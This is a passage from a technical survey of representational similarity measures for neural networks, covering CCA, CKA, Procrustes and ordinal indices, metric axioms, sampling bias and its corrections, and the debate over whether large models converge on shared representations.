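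The argument covers only the last layer, and only models with more possible outputs than dimensions. It also supports a narrower invariance than CCA has. A linear map of the embeddings leaves the outputs unchanged only if the unembeddings change to match, but CCA compares the embeddings and unembeddings separately, so it doesn't check this. Nielsen and colleagues show that average CCA can be 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings while the output distributions differ. They therefore propose a dissimilarity that uses the unembeddings to determine the linear map A and is zero only when the outputs agree.

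### When single units matter

A measure that ignores rotation treats the axes of a representation as arbitrary, but sometimes they are not arbitrary. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings in which each axis runs between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating the embeddings would preserve the distances between words but make the axes meaningless. There is also evidence that individual units in separately trained networks have similar responses, as do small regions in different people's brains. A measure that ignores only permutations can detect this unit-by-unit similarity, but one that also ignores rotations can't.

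Measures of the second kind are less reliable if networks combine several features in one unit. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, as long as only a few features are active at a time. Two networks may then represent the same features but mix them differently across their units.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) calculates how mixing features within units lowers a score that averages the correlations between paired units. If each unit of one network represents a single feature and each unit of the other mixes n features equally, the best correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the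 best correlation is 0.5.

They then trained small networks to compress 64 features, each active in about 10% of the inputs, into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks of the same size with different starting weights did mix their shared features differently. For almost every unit, the most similar mixture in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Longon and colleagues next trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to rewrite its activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number would stand for one feature. Matching these numbers instead of the units raised the score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for networks with 8 units, possibly because these had few features in common.

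Results on full-size image networks were less consistent. Sparse autoencoders raised the matching score between two vision transformers at both depths tested. Between two ResNet50s, they raised it in a late layer but lowered it in a middle one. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the autoencoders may have raised the scores by constructing new features rather than separating existing ones.

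A rotation-invariant measure can still be affected by how networks mix features into units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows this for networks that compress n features into a smaller number of units, m. Unlike a rotation, this compression loses dimensions, and two networks can compress the same features differently. If both use independent random mixtures and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, linear CKA is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. For 1,000 features in 100 units, the paper's formula gives about 0.09, even though the two networks represent the same features.

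Ignoring all linear maps doesn't help either, because no linear map turns one network's representation into the other's. The two networks keep different 100-dimensional slices of a 1,000-dimensional space, so linear regression recovers only about a tenth of the variance, and the average squared canonical correlation is also about 0.1. A non-linear decoder can still recover the features if few enough are active at once. With 10 of 1,000 active, this takes on the order of 10 × ln(1,000/10) ≈ 46 units.

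The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs that shared only part of their features had a higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the networks with partial overlap compressed their features less. The size of this effect in real networks is uncertain, since separately trained networks may not mix features independently. However, Liu and colleagues found that in most pairs of vision models and layers they tested, features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the other model's activations better than the raw activations did.

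### Ordering the criteria by strength

Neighbour overlap ignores many nonlinear changes. It is one of the relations ordered in the table. Shi and colleagues prove that if two representations agree exactly on one of these relations, they also agree exactly on all those below it, provided that no two distances within a representation are equal.

| Relation between inputs | Measure that depends only on this relation |
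|---|---|
| All distances | Procrustes distance without scaling |
| Distances up to a common factor | Linear CKA |
| Squared distances up to a common factor and an added constant | RSA with Pearson correlation |
| Order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA with Spearman correlation |
| Each input's ranking of the others by distance | Triplet similarity |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |

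Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) introduce triplet similarity in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. It is the share of input triples for which two networks agree on whether the first input is closer to the second or to the third. They prove that the score is perfect if and only if each input has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks, for every k. They also note that, under suitable conditions, the order of distances among enough inputs determines the representation up to rotation, translation and scaling. A measure based on order may therefore ignore fewer changes than it appears to.

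The order of all distances determines the rankings from each input. It also determines the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. But the rankings don't determine the tree, and the tree doesn't determine the rankings. In the rectangle, a and b are close together, as are c and d, and the sides a–c and b–d are equally long. If b–d is made slightly longer in one network and a–c in another, every input still ranks the others in the same way, but the tree links the two pairs through a–c in the first network and through b–d in the second.

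The tree doesn't determine the neighbours either. Inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line give the same tree as inputs at 0, 4, 6 and 7, a chain from left to right. But the second input's nearest neighbour is the first input in the first case and the third input in the second. In practice the two branches overlap heavily, because the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Among 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, such links made up a median of 88% to 89% of the tree links that both models shared.

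The ordering says nothing about scores that are merely high. Suppose two networks with one unit each respond to six inputs as follows:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 100 | 101 | 103 | −100 | −101 | −103 |
| Second network | 100 | 103 | 101 | −100 | −103 | −101 |

The two networks have a linear CKA of 0.9997, but no input has the same nearest neighbour in both. If the CKA were exactly 1, all the nearest neighbours would match.

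Linear invariance doesn't fit into the ordering. Shrinking the rectangle's long side to a quarter of its length leaves CCA at 1 but changes every input's nearest neighbour.

Shi and colleagues give one reason for a measure to ignore changes that stretch distances but keep their order. They use this order to explain conflicting findings on whether large models converge. Contrastive learning trains a network to place related inputs close together. In a simplified setting, two common contrastive objectives lead to the same order of distances as the data grow, but a squared distance D in one network becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a fixed temperature. CKA then stays below 1 although both networks have learned the same relation. But this may matter little for existing models. In the 136 pairs above, allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line when fitting the two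 models' squared distances explained only a further 0.04% to 0.12% of the discrepancy at the median.

### What reads the representation?

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different things about what uses the activations. Raghu's argument assumes that the next layer can adjust its weights to compensate for the change, and the identifiability argument assumes the same of the unembeddings. Kornblith's assumes a readout that gradient descent trains for a limited time, which makes low-variance directions harder to use.

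GULP, another measure in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, makes this dependence explicit. It measures how far apart the predictions of two linear readouts can be, one fitted to each representation, with a penalty λ on large weights. GULP ignores every invertible linear map when λ = 0, but with a positive λ it still ignores rotations and not invertible linear maps in general.

| What reads the activations | Changes that make no difference to it |
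|---|---|
| A linear readout free to use any weights | Any invertible linear map |
| A linear readout with penalised weights | Rotation |
| A person inspecting units one at a time | Permutation |
| A decoder that recovers sparse features | A different mixture of the same features, if they remain recoverable |
| A search for the most similar inputs | Any change that keeps each input's ranking of the others |
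| A later layer with fixed weights | Only changes that its weights cancel out |

The last row is the strictest. If W is fixed, replacing X with XA changes the next layer's input from XW to XAW, and even swapping two units can change the model's answer. None of the measures in this section would detect the swap.

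## Must a measure be a distance in the mathematical sense?

The nine properties that Legendre and De Cáceres require of a dissimilarity index don't include the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Williams and colleagues do require it of measures for neural networks. Subtracting linear CKA or average CCA from 1 gives a dissimilarity that breaks this rule.

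### The axioms

A function d is a metric on representations if it meets three conditions for all X, Y and Z:

- Equivalence: d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent.
- Symmetry: d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
- Triangle inequality: d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

In ordinary geometry, only identical points are at distance zero. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers usually relax this requirement for networks, so that a distance of zero means two representations differ only by a transformation the measure ignores. Strictly speaking, Procrustes distance is therefore a metric on classes of equivalent representations rather than on the matrices themselves.

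*Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) points out that if a function meets the other two conditions and gives zero for identical representations, we can always declare any two representations at distance zero equivalent. The first axiom therefore restricts a measure only if we have decided beforehand which representations should count as equivalent.

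### A shortcut through a third model

Suppose three models see the four inputs from the earlier example. Model A has one feature, which separates a and b from c and d. Model C also has one feature, which separates a and c from b and d. Model B has both features with equal variance, so its inputs form the square.

| Distance | A to B | B to C | Sum | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − linear CKA | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 |
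| Arccosine of linear CKA | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| Procrustes distance | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 |
| 1 − average CCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Linear CKA is 0.707 between A and B, 0.707 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. If we take 1 − CKA as the distance, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.586, which is less than the distance of 1 from A to C, so 1 − CKA violates the triangle inequality.

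1 − CKA can break the triangle inequality because it behaves like a squared distance. If we scale two kernel matrices to size 1, the squared straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2 × CKA. Squared distances can break the triangle inequality even for points on a line. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

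Williams and colleagues turn CKA into a distance by taking its arccosine, which gives the angle between the two kernel matrices. When scaled to size 1, the matrices are points on a sphere, and the angle is the length of the shortest route between them along its surface, so going through a third point can't be shorter. The square root √(2 − 2 × CKA) also works because it is the straight-line distance between the same two points.

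Neither repair works for average CCA as defined earlier, which divides by the number of features in the narrower representation. It gives 1 for A and B and for B and C, but 0 for A and C. We can't treat models at distance zero as equivalent here, because A and C would both be equivalent to B despite having nothing in common with each other. The arccosine does give a metric if both representations have the same number of dimensions, the case that Williams and colleagues treat. If the numbers differ, dividing by their geometric mean instead of the smaller one solves the problem, and A and B are then 45° apart.

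### Generalised shape metrics

Williams and colleagues also give a general recipe for building metrics, which they call generalised shape metrics. The user first puts all representations into a common form, for example by centring them and padding the narrower ones with zeros. The user then chooses a set G of transformations to ignore, and the distance is what remains after the best alignment:

d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖X − YT‖

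This is a metric if G is a group and its members preserve distances between representations. G is a group if it includes the transformation that changes nothing, if every transformation in it can be undone by one in it, and if performing any two in a row is equivalent to performing a single one in it. For linear maps, these conditions leave only rotations and reflections, or a smaller group of them such as the permutations.

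Symmetry follows because if T is the best way to align Y with X, undoing T aligns X with Y and leaves the same error. For the triangle inequality, take a third representation Z. Let S be the best alignment of Z with X, and R the best alignment of Y with Z. Performing R and then S is one way to align Y with X, though perhaps not the best, so

d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YRS‖ ≤ ‖X − ZS‖ + ‖ZS − YRS‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)

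The second step is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices. In the last step, ‖ZS − YRS‖ = ‖Z − YR‖ because S preserves distances.

The proof fails if G includes rescaling. If X has size 1, Y has size 100 and the angle between them is 60°, shrinking Y to fit X leaves an error of 0.87, but stretching X to fit Y leaves an error of 87. A user who wants to ignore scale must therefore remove it first, by dividing each matrix by its size. Similarly, a user who wants to ignore all invertible linear maps can first whiten both representations. Any two that differed by such a map will then differ only by a rotation.

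The recipe also allows metrics for particular architectures. A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters at every position in an image. Researchers usually flatten its output into one long list per image before comparing layers. Rotating this list can mix positions, so a measure that ignores rotations can't distinguish an orderly layer from the same layer with its positions scrambled. Williams and colleagues propose a metric that allows only rotations among the filters and shifts of the whole picture. In a test on images of handwritten digits, it treated shifted pictures as equivalent and scrambled ones as different.

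### Counting agreements about order

A measure can also be a metric without any alignment. One example is triplet similarity (TSI) from Soares and colleagues, the share of input triples for which two networks agree on which of the other two inputs is closer to the first. Their second index, QSI, is the share of sets of four inputs for which the networks agree on which of two separate pairs is closer together.

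Soares and colleagues prove that 1 − TSI and 1 − QSI are metrics. Each network's answers form a list with "closer", "farther" or "equal" for every question, and 1 − TSI is the share of places where two lists differ, known as the normalised Hamming distance. If networks A and C give different answers to a question, network B's answer must differ from at least one of theirs. The distance between A and C therefore can't exceed the sum of the distances between A and B and between B and C.

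The distances based on TSI and QSI are both metrics, but they differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Suppose a network places four inputs at 0, 1, 10 and 12 on a line, and an update moves the last one to 11. From each input, the other three are still in the same order of distance, so TSI is 1 and the distance based on it is zero. QSI falls to 1/3 because only one of its three comparisons has the same result as before: the first and fourth inputs are still farther apart than the second and third. The first two inputs were closer together than the last two, and the first and third were closer together than the second and fourth, but the update makes the distances equal in both comparisons.

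### What a metric makes possible

Many methods for large collections assume the triangle inequality. In clustering, it guarantees that two models within 10° of the same cluster centre are within 20° of each other. In nearest-neighbour search, it allows a program to skip candidates. If a new model is 80° from a reference model, and a stored model is 10° from that reference, then the new and stored models are at least 70° apart, so a search for models closer than 70° to the new one can skip the stored model.

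The same reasoning with 1 − CKA gives wrong answers. The two known distances are 0.826 and 0.015, which would put the third at 0.811 or more. But it can be as low as 0.658, so the program could discard the model it was looking for.

Violations of the triangle inequality occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain using 1 minus the Procrustes similarity, and 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. RSA with Spearman correlation gave violations for 14 of the same pairs. In the first layer of a large set of image networks, 1 minus the Procrustes similarity gave violations for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs. Switching to the arccosine changed how the brain regions clustered, and the two clustering trees were only about 85% similar.

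Averaging and regression need more than the triangle inequality, because they work on coordinates. The square-root version of CKA is a straight-line distance between scaled kernel matrices, so these matrices give exact coordinates. The average of several models' matrices is also a valid kernel matrix. Procrustes distances don't generally fit into a flat space, so Williams and colleagues looked for coordinates that approximate the angular version. About 20 dimensions were enough for a good fit. With enough dimensions, 95% of distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the image networks. Two dimensions, a common choice for plots, distorted the distances badly.

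A regression model given these coordinates predicted where a brain region sits in the anatomical hierarchy. Another predicted an image network's test accuracy moderately well even from the coordinates of its first layer, although this layer had the same design in every network.

### The case against requiring it

Bray-Curtis dissimilarity violates the triangle inequality, yet it has all nine properties that Legendre and De Cáceres consider necessary. In the earlier example of three plots, the dissimilarities between the plot with all five species and each of the other two add up to less than the dissimilarity between those two, as happened with model B. As with CKA, taking the square root makes the index satisfy the triangle inequality. It also makes Bray-Curtis Euclidean.

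Taking the square root doesn't turn every index on their list into a distance. Kulczynski's index also has the nine properties, but its square root can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose one site has a single species, a second has nine different ones and a third has all ten. The square root of the index is 0.67 between the first and third sites and 0.22 between the second and third. These add up to 0.89, which is less than the value of 1 between the first and second. But Legendre and De Cáceres show that a region's total beta diversity can be calculated even from dissimilarities that don't fit into Euclidean space, so ecologists don't need the geometry for some summaries.

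Symmetry is also questionable when the purpose is prediction. In the earlier example, an update collapsed the rectangle X into the line Z. Regression predicts Z perfectly from X, but recovers only 80% of X's variance from Z. This difference shows that the model lost information instead of gaining it. A symmetric measure can't show this, because it gives the same score for the update and its reversal. Someone monitoring a model may care more about the direction of the change than its size.

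A similar defense applies to average CCA. Its scores of 1, 1 and 0 correctly show whether one model's features include the other's. B includes the features of both A and C, but A and C need not share any. Such a measure is misleading only when someone treats its scores as distances.

The axioms also don't guarantee a useful measure. A function that gives 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others satisfies all three, but it gives a slight change the same value as a complete one.

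### Paths and single comparisons

The triangle inequality matters most when someone adds up change during training. Suppose feature b gradually replaces feature a, so that a model moves from A to C through intermediate mixtures, and a researcher saves checkpoints at equal angles along the way. The total depends on the measure and, for 1 − CKA, on how often the researcher saves the model:

| Steps from A to C | Sum of 1 − CKA | Sum of √(2 − 2 × CKA) | Sum of arccosines |
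|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 90° |
| 2 | 0.586 | 1.531 | 90° |
| 9 | 0.137 | 1.569 | 90° |
| 90 | 0.014 | 1.571 | 90° |

When the model's only feature is completely replaced in 90 steps, the values of 1 − CKA for the steps add up to almost zero. For small angles, 1 − CKA is proportional to the square of the angle, so taking twice as many steps of half the size halves the total. A limit on the change per update would have the same weakness, because a developer could stay within it by making many small updates.

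If a measure is a metric, the total distance along a path can't be smaller than the direct distance from start to finish. It can be much larger, because every fluctuation in a model's representation adds to the total, even if the representation ends up where it began. A long path alone therefore isn't evidence of lasting change.

If researchers compare every checkpoint with the same reference, they don't have to add up steps, so they don't need the triangle inequality. Soares and colleagues did this for an image model, using its final state as the reference. TSI rose from about 0.5, the value expected for unrelated representations, to 1.

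The triangle inequality matters even less when comparing a model before and after a single update, because there is no third model. Taking the arccosine of CKA never changes which of two updates looks larger. For the update that merged inputs a and b, it turns a CKA of 0.970 into an angle of 14°.

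## How far does a score depend on the inputs sampled?

Small samples can make two ecological communities look more different than they are, but they can make two networks that have nothing in common look almost identical under linear CKA.

Suppose X and Y each have d features for n inputs, and every number is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The two matrices are unrelated, so with unlimited inputs their CKA would be 0. To see what it is with n inputs, we can use the form of the formula based on inner products between features:

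CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages n − 1 (rather than n, because centring removes one degree of freedom). The numerator is the sum of these squares, so it is about d²(n − 1).

XᵀX has d diagonal entries, each the sum of squares of one feature, and the square of such an entry averages (n − 1)(n + 1). The other d(d − 1) entries behave like those of YᵀX. Adding them up gives ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ d(n − 1)(n + d), and the same holds for Y. Dividing leaves

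CKA ≈ d/(d + n)

The similarity score between two unrelated networks with 1,000 features each is about 0.91 on 100 inputs, 0.5 on 1,000 and 0.09 on 10,000. Getting the score below 0.01 takes about 99 times as many inputs as features.

The high score comes mainly from the diagonals of the kernel matrices, which compare each input with itself. With 1,000 features, an input's activations have an inner product of about 1,000 with themselves but only about 30, positive or negative, with those of another input. On 100 inputs, both networks' kernel matrices are therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

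If the widths differ, the score is roughly the geometric mean of the two values of d/(d + n), where d is the number of features and n the number of inputs, so a wider layer scores higher even if it is no more similar. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. Its approximation of the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

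They also compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 kinds of object. CKA increased from layer to layer, but it increased in almost the same way after they shuffled the scans so that scans and images no longer matched. The increase is therefore not good evidence that later layers resemble the visual cortex more.

### Removing the self-comparisons

The usual correction leaves out the diagonals. Let K̃ and L̃ be the kernel matrices before centring, with their diagonal entries set to zero. An unbiased estimate of the inner product between the centred kernels is

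S(X, Y) = [Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ K̃ᵢⱼ)(Σ L̃ᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ⱼₖ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where each sum runs over all its indices. The second and third terms do the centring. Subtracting row and column means in the usual way would bring the self-comparisons back in, because those means include the diagonal.

Debiased CKA is S(X, Y)/√(S(X, X) S(Y, Y)). It needs at least four inputs and can be negative. Shi and colleagues prove that if we pair the inputs of two networks at random, its average is 0 and its mean square is 2/(n(n − 3)). With 100 randomly paired inputs, it is therefore typically about 0.014 away from 0, whereas the chance level of uncorrected CKA can be 0.91. In the brain study, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. It was slightly positive for correctly matched brain scans, but not for magnetic recordings of brain activity, for which the uncorrected score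 was high.

This correction assumes that the researcher has recorded every unit of interest and sampled only the inputs, which is realistic for an artificial network but not for a brain. Suppose the recorded neurons are a random sample from a far larger population in which no two inputs produce related responses. Two such populations have the same kernel matrix, a multiple of the identity, so their true CKA is 1. The uncorrected estimate is still about d/(d + n), which is now too low. A score of 0.91 therefore overstates the similarity if the 1,000 features are the whole layer, and understates it if they are a sample from such a population.

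### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Debiased CKA still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator.

In their proof, every neuron of one system responds with the same pattern. Each neuron sampled from the other system has this pattern with probability p and a second, perpendicular pattern otherwise. The true values are

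CKA = p/√(p² + (1 − p)²)

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√p

The only information a sample gives about p is how many of its N neurons have the first pattern. So the average of any estimator over all possible samples is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. Neither expression is a polynomial in p, so no estimator of either one can be right on average over a whole range of values of p.

A similar example applies to artificial networks, where only the inputs are sampled. Suppose two networks have one unit each, one responding only to cats and the other only to dogs. Cats and dogs each make up a share p of the inputs. CKA between single units is their squared correlation, here p²/(1 − p)², and the Procrustes similarity is p/(1 − p). Neither is a polynomial in p, so more careful estimation cannot completely remove the bias here either.

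Xiong and colleagues therefore study the centred kernel distance (CKD), which leaves out the division by the norms. If the two systems have d₁ and d₂ neurons, then with unlimited samples

CKD² = ‖K/d₁ − L/d₂‖²/n²

In their example, this is the polynomial 2(1 − p)². The unbiased estimate is S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y), computed from kernel matrices divided by the number of neurons. If the neurons are a sample, S(X, X) and S(Y, Y) must also leave out comparisons of a neuron with itself. Ecologists have the same choice at order 2, where they can estimate Simpson's Σpᵢ² without bias, but not its effective number, 1/Σpᵢ².

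The main theorem bounds the variance of the estimate. For n inputs and samples of N₁ and N₂ neurons, let ε = 1/n + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. Then

variance < C × (CKD² × ε + ε²)

The constant C depends on the largest fourth central moment of any neuron's responses. The dimension of the inputs doesn't appear in the rate, whereas the number of images needed to learn how a single neuron responds to every possible image can grow exponentially with that dimension.

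The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the neurons are independent draws from their populations. It also assumes that the average fourth power of each neuron's response stays within a finite limit common to all neurons. Random noise in the responses causes no bias if it is independent across neurons. If neurons share noise, the estimator needs two presentations of each input.

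The bound suggests that, with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, adding neurons helps more than adding inputs. At those sizes ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs reduce it only to 0.0201, while ten times as many neurons reduce it to 0.003. Trained image networks and recordings from monkeys followed this pattern. But the constant in the proof is far too large for the bound to give a useful error range, so Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling the inputs and neurons together. Resampling is also unreliable when the true distance is near zero.

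CKD has drawbacks. It changes when all of a layer's activations double in size, and, like CKA, it weights each pattern by the square of its variance. In the earlier example, where a pattern with 10% of the variance replaces another, the squared distance is only 1.2% of what it would be if both patterns changed. Morisita's index has the same trade-off between reliability and sensitivity. Xiong and colleagues don't argue that CKD is better than other measures in general.

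### Calibration against random pairs

Another approach, which works for any measure, is to shuffle the rows of Y so that each row of X is paired with a random row of Y, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The results show how high the score gets when the pairing carries no information.

In the four-input example, shuffling the line Z pairs its inputs in one of three equally likely ways. CKA with the rectangle X is 0.970 if the pairs lie at opposite ends of the long side, 0.243 if they lie at opposite ends of the short side, and 0 if they lie on the diagonals. The average is 0.404. A third of shuffles give 0.970, so a score that high on four inputs is no evidence of a relationship.

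For linear CKA we can calculate this average without shuffling. Shi and colleagues give it as

average CKA under random pairing = √(PR(X) × PR(Y))/(n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions. In the example, √(1.47 × 1)/3 = 0.404. The chance level of CKA therefore depends on a layer's effective dimension rather than on its width. For neighbour overlap it is k/(n − 1), whatever the network.

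Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this idea into a general procedure. They shuffle 200 times and take a threshold c that chance exceeds about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score s becomes

calibrated score = (s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score. In simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that the maximum rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Their procedure therefore applies each shuffle to all layers at once and takes the maximum again, so that the threshold is also based on maximum scores.

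The shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffles have to preserve the groups. Calibration removes only the similarity that would arise without any relationship between the inputs. For example, the average RSA score under shuffling is zero, so subtracting it would leave all of the 0.50 that untrained speech networks scored in the study by Khaous and Wisniewski. Measuring what training contributed requires untrained networks as the baseline.

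### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They took 1,024 image-caption pairs and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. The similarity between the two kinds of models' representations rose with the capability of the language model.

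Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Some layers had eight times as many features as inputs, a ratio at which unrelated Gaussian features would have a CKA of 0.89. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

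*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. After calibration, this share also rose with model size. The paper then gives less weight to shared links whose relative lengths differ between the models. Under its middle setting, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37. The more closely lengths had to match, the weaker the trend with model size became, for both neighbours and trees. The paper concludes that models converge on relations between inputs at every scale, but much less on distances.

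The spanning tree may be less global than it seems. In the study by Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees were links to a nearest neighbour. Such links make up 84% to 85% of each tree, so tree overlap mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs. This is evidence of shared structure beyond neighbourhoods, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this shared structure grows with model size.

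They also dispute that calibration shows a lack of global convergence. When a score is the maximum over pairs of layers, its threshold roughly follows the highest chance level of any pair, which may not be the pair with the highest raw score. If larger models contain layers with a higher effective dimension, their threshold is higher. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has 0.35 and 0.20. After calibration, the small model scores 0.22 and the large one 0.19.

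In the next table, the trend is the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, and calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06. The reversal on LLaMA-1 is therefore poor evidence that larger models diverge. It is also based on only three model sizes, which would fall in any given order by chance one time in six.

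Calibrating the maximum still keeps researchers from declaring a similarity that chance could explain. It causes problems when they use the calibrated value to compare models with different thresholds. In both studies, agreement about neighbours still grows after calibration, but global convergence remains an open question.

Even the trend for neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each input's activations to unit length. With clipping, the trend halfway through the BLOOMZ models was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

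Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that it falls sharply on larger sets, and took this as evidence that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues measured it with ten neighbours on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. From the smallest set to the largest, the median for pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006. The median therefore rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times the chance level.

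In a larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the measure compares finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the scores stayed nearly stable. A score based on ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs is therefore comparable with one based on 100 among 10,000, but not with one based on ten among 10,000.

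### The choice of inputs

None of these corrections helps if the inputs are the wrong ones for the question. Suppose two models see four animals and four vehicles. Both have a strong feature that is 3 for animals and −3 for vehicles. Each also has a weak feature that is zero for vehicles and divides the animals into two pairs:

| | Cat | Dog | Hawk | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feature of the first model | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
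| Weak feature of the second model | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

On all eight inputs, linear CKA is 72²/(72² + 4²) = 0.997. On the animals alone, the strong feature is constant, so centring removes it, and CKA is 0. Collecting a million more inputs in the same proportions would not reveal the disagreement on the animals. Xiong and colleagues' bound would not reveal it either, because it concerns the error for one fixed distribution of inputs.

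Khaous and Wisniewski argue that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. They measured how much more accurately trained speech models recovered a reference arrangement of vowels than simple spectral features did, and how various choices about the comparison changed this gap. The reference places each vowel according to the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing recovers from the recordings. Because the reference doesn't depend on the models, they could check whether a choice made a conclusion less accurate.

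One study drew 500 random subsets of each of several sizes from the 28 vowel categories of English. For one trained model and one set of spectral features, the gap averaged 0.055 with five vowels and was 0.059 with all 28, so the number of vowels had little effect on the average. But the gaps from two random sets of five differed by 0.146 on average, so the result depended heavily on which vowels were drawn.

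The table shows how much each choice changed the gap between trained models and spectral features. Changes are given as a fraction of the distance between an untrained network's RSA score and a perfect score. The gap itself is 9.4% of this distance.

| Choice | Alternatives | Shift in the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vowels to include | 25th and 75th percentile of random sets of 14 | 10.7% | 9.5 to 12.1% |
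| Shortest recording of a vowel to keep | 0 or 100 milliseconds | 8.6% | −4.1 to 21.1% |
| How finely to divide the vowels | 28 or 12 categories | 8.3% | −7.9 to 16.6% |
| Which layer to use | the best one or a fixed depth | −4.9% | −12.0 to −0.8% |
| How to average recordings of a vowel | mean or median | 0.8% | −2.5 to 4.0% |

Changing the measure had less effect. The gap was 9.4% under RSA, 8.7% under CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes, each on a scale from an untrained network's score on that measure to a perfect score.

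Some choices also favour particular models. Merging the 28 vowels into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.123 and those of the six strongest by only 0.028. It also reduced a strong speech model's lead over its untrained versions from 0.317 to 0.224.

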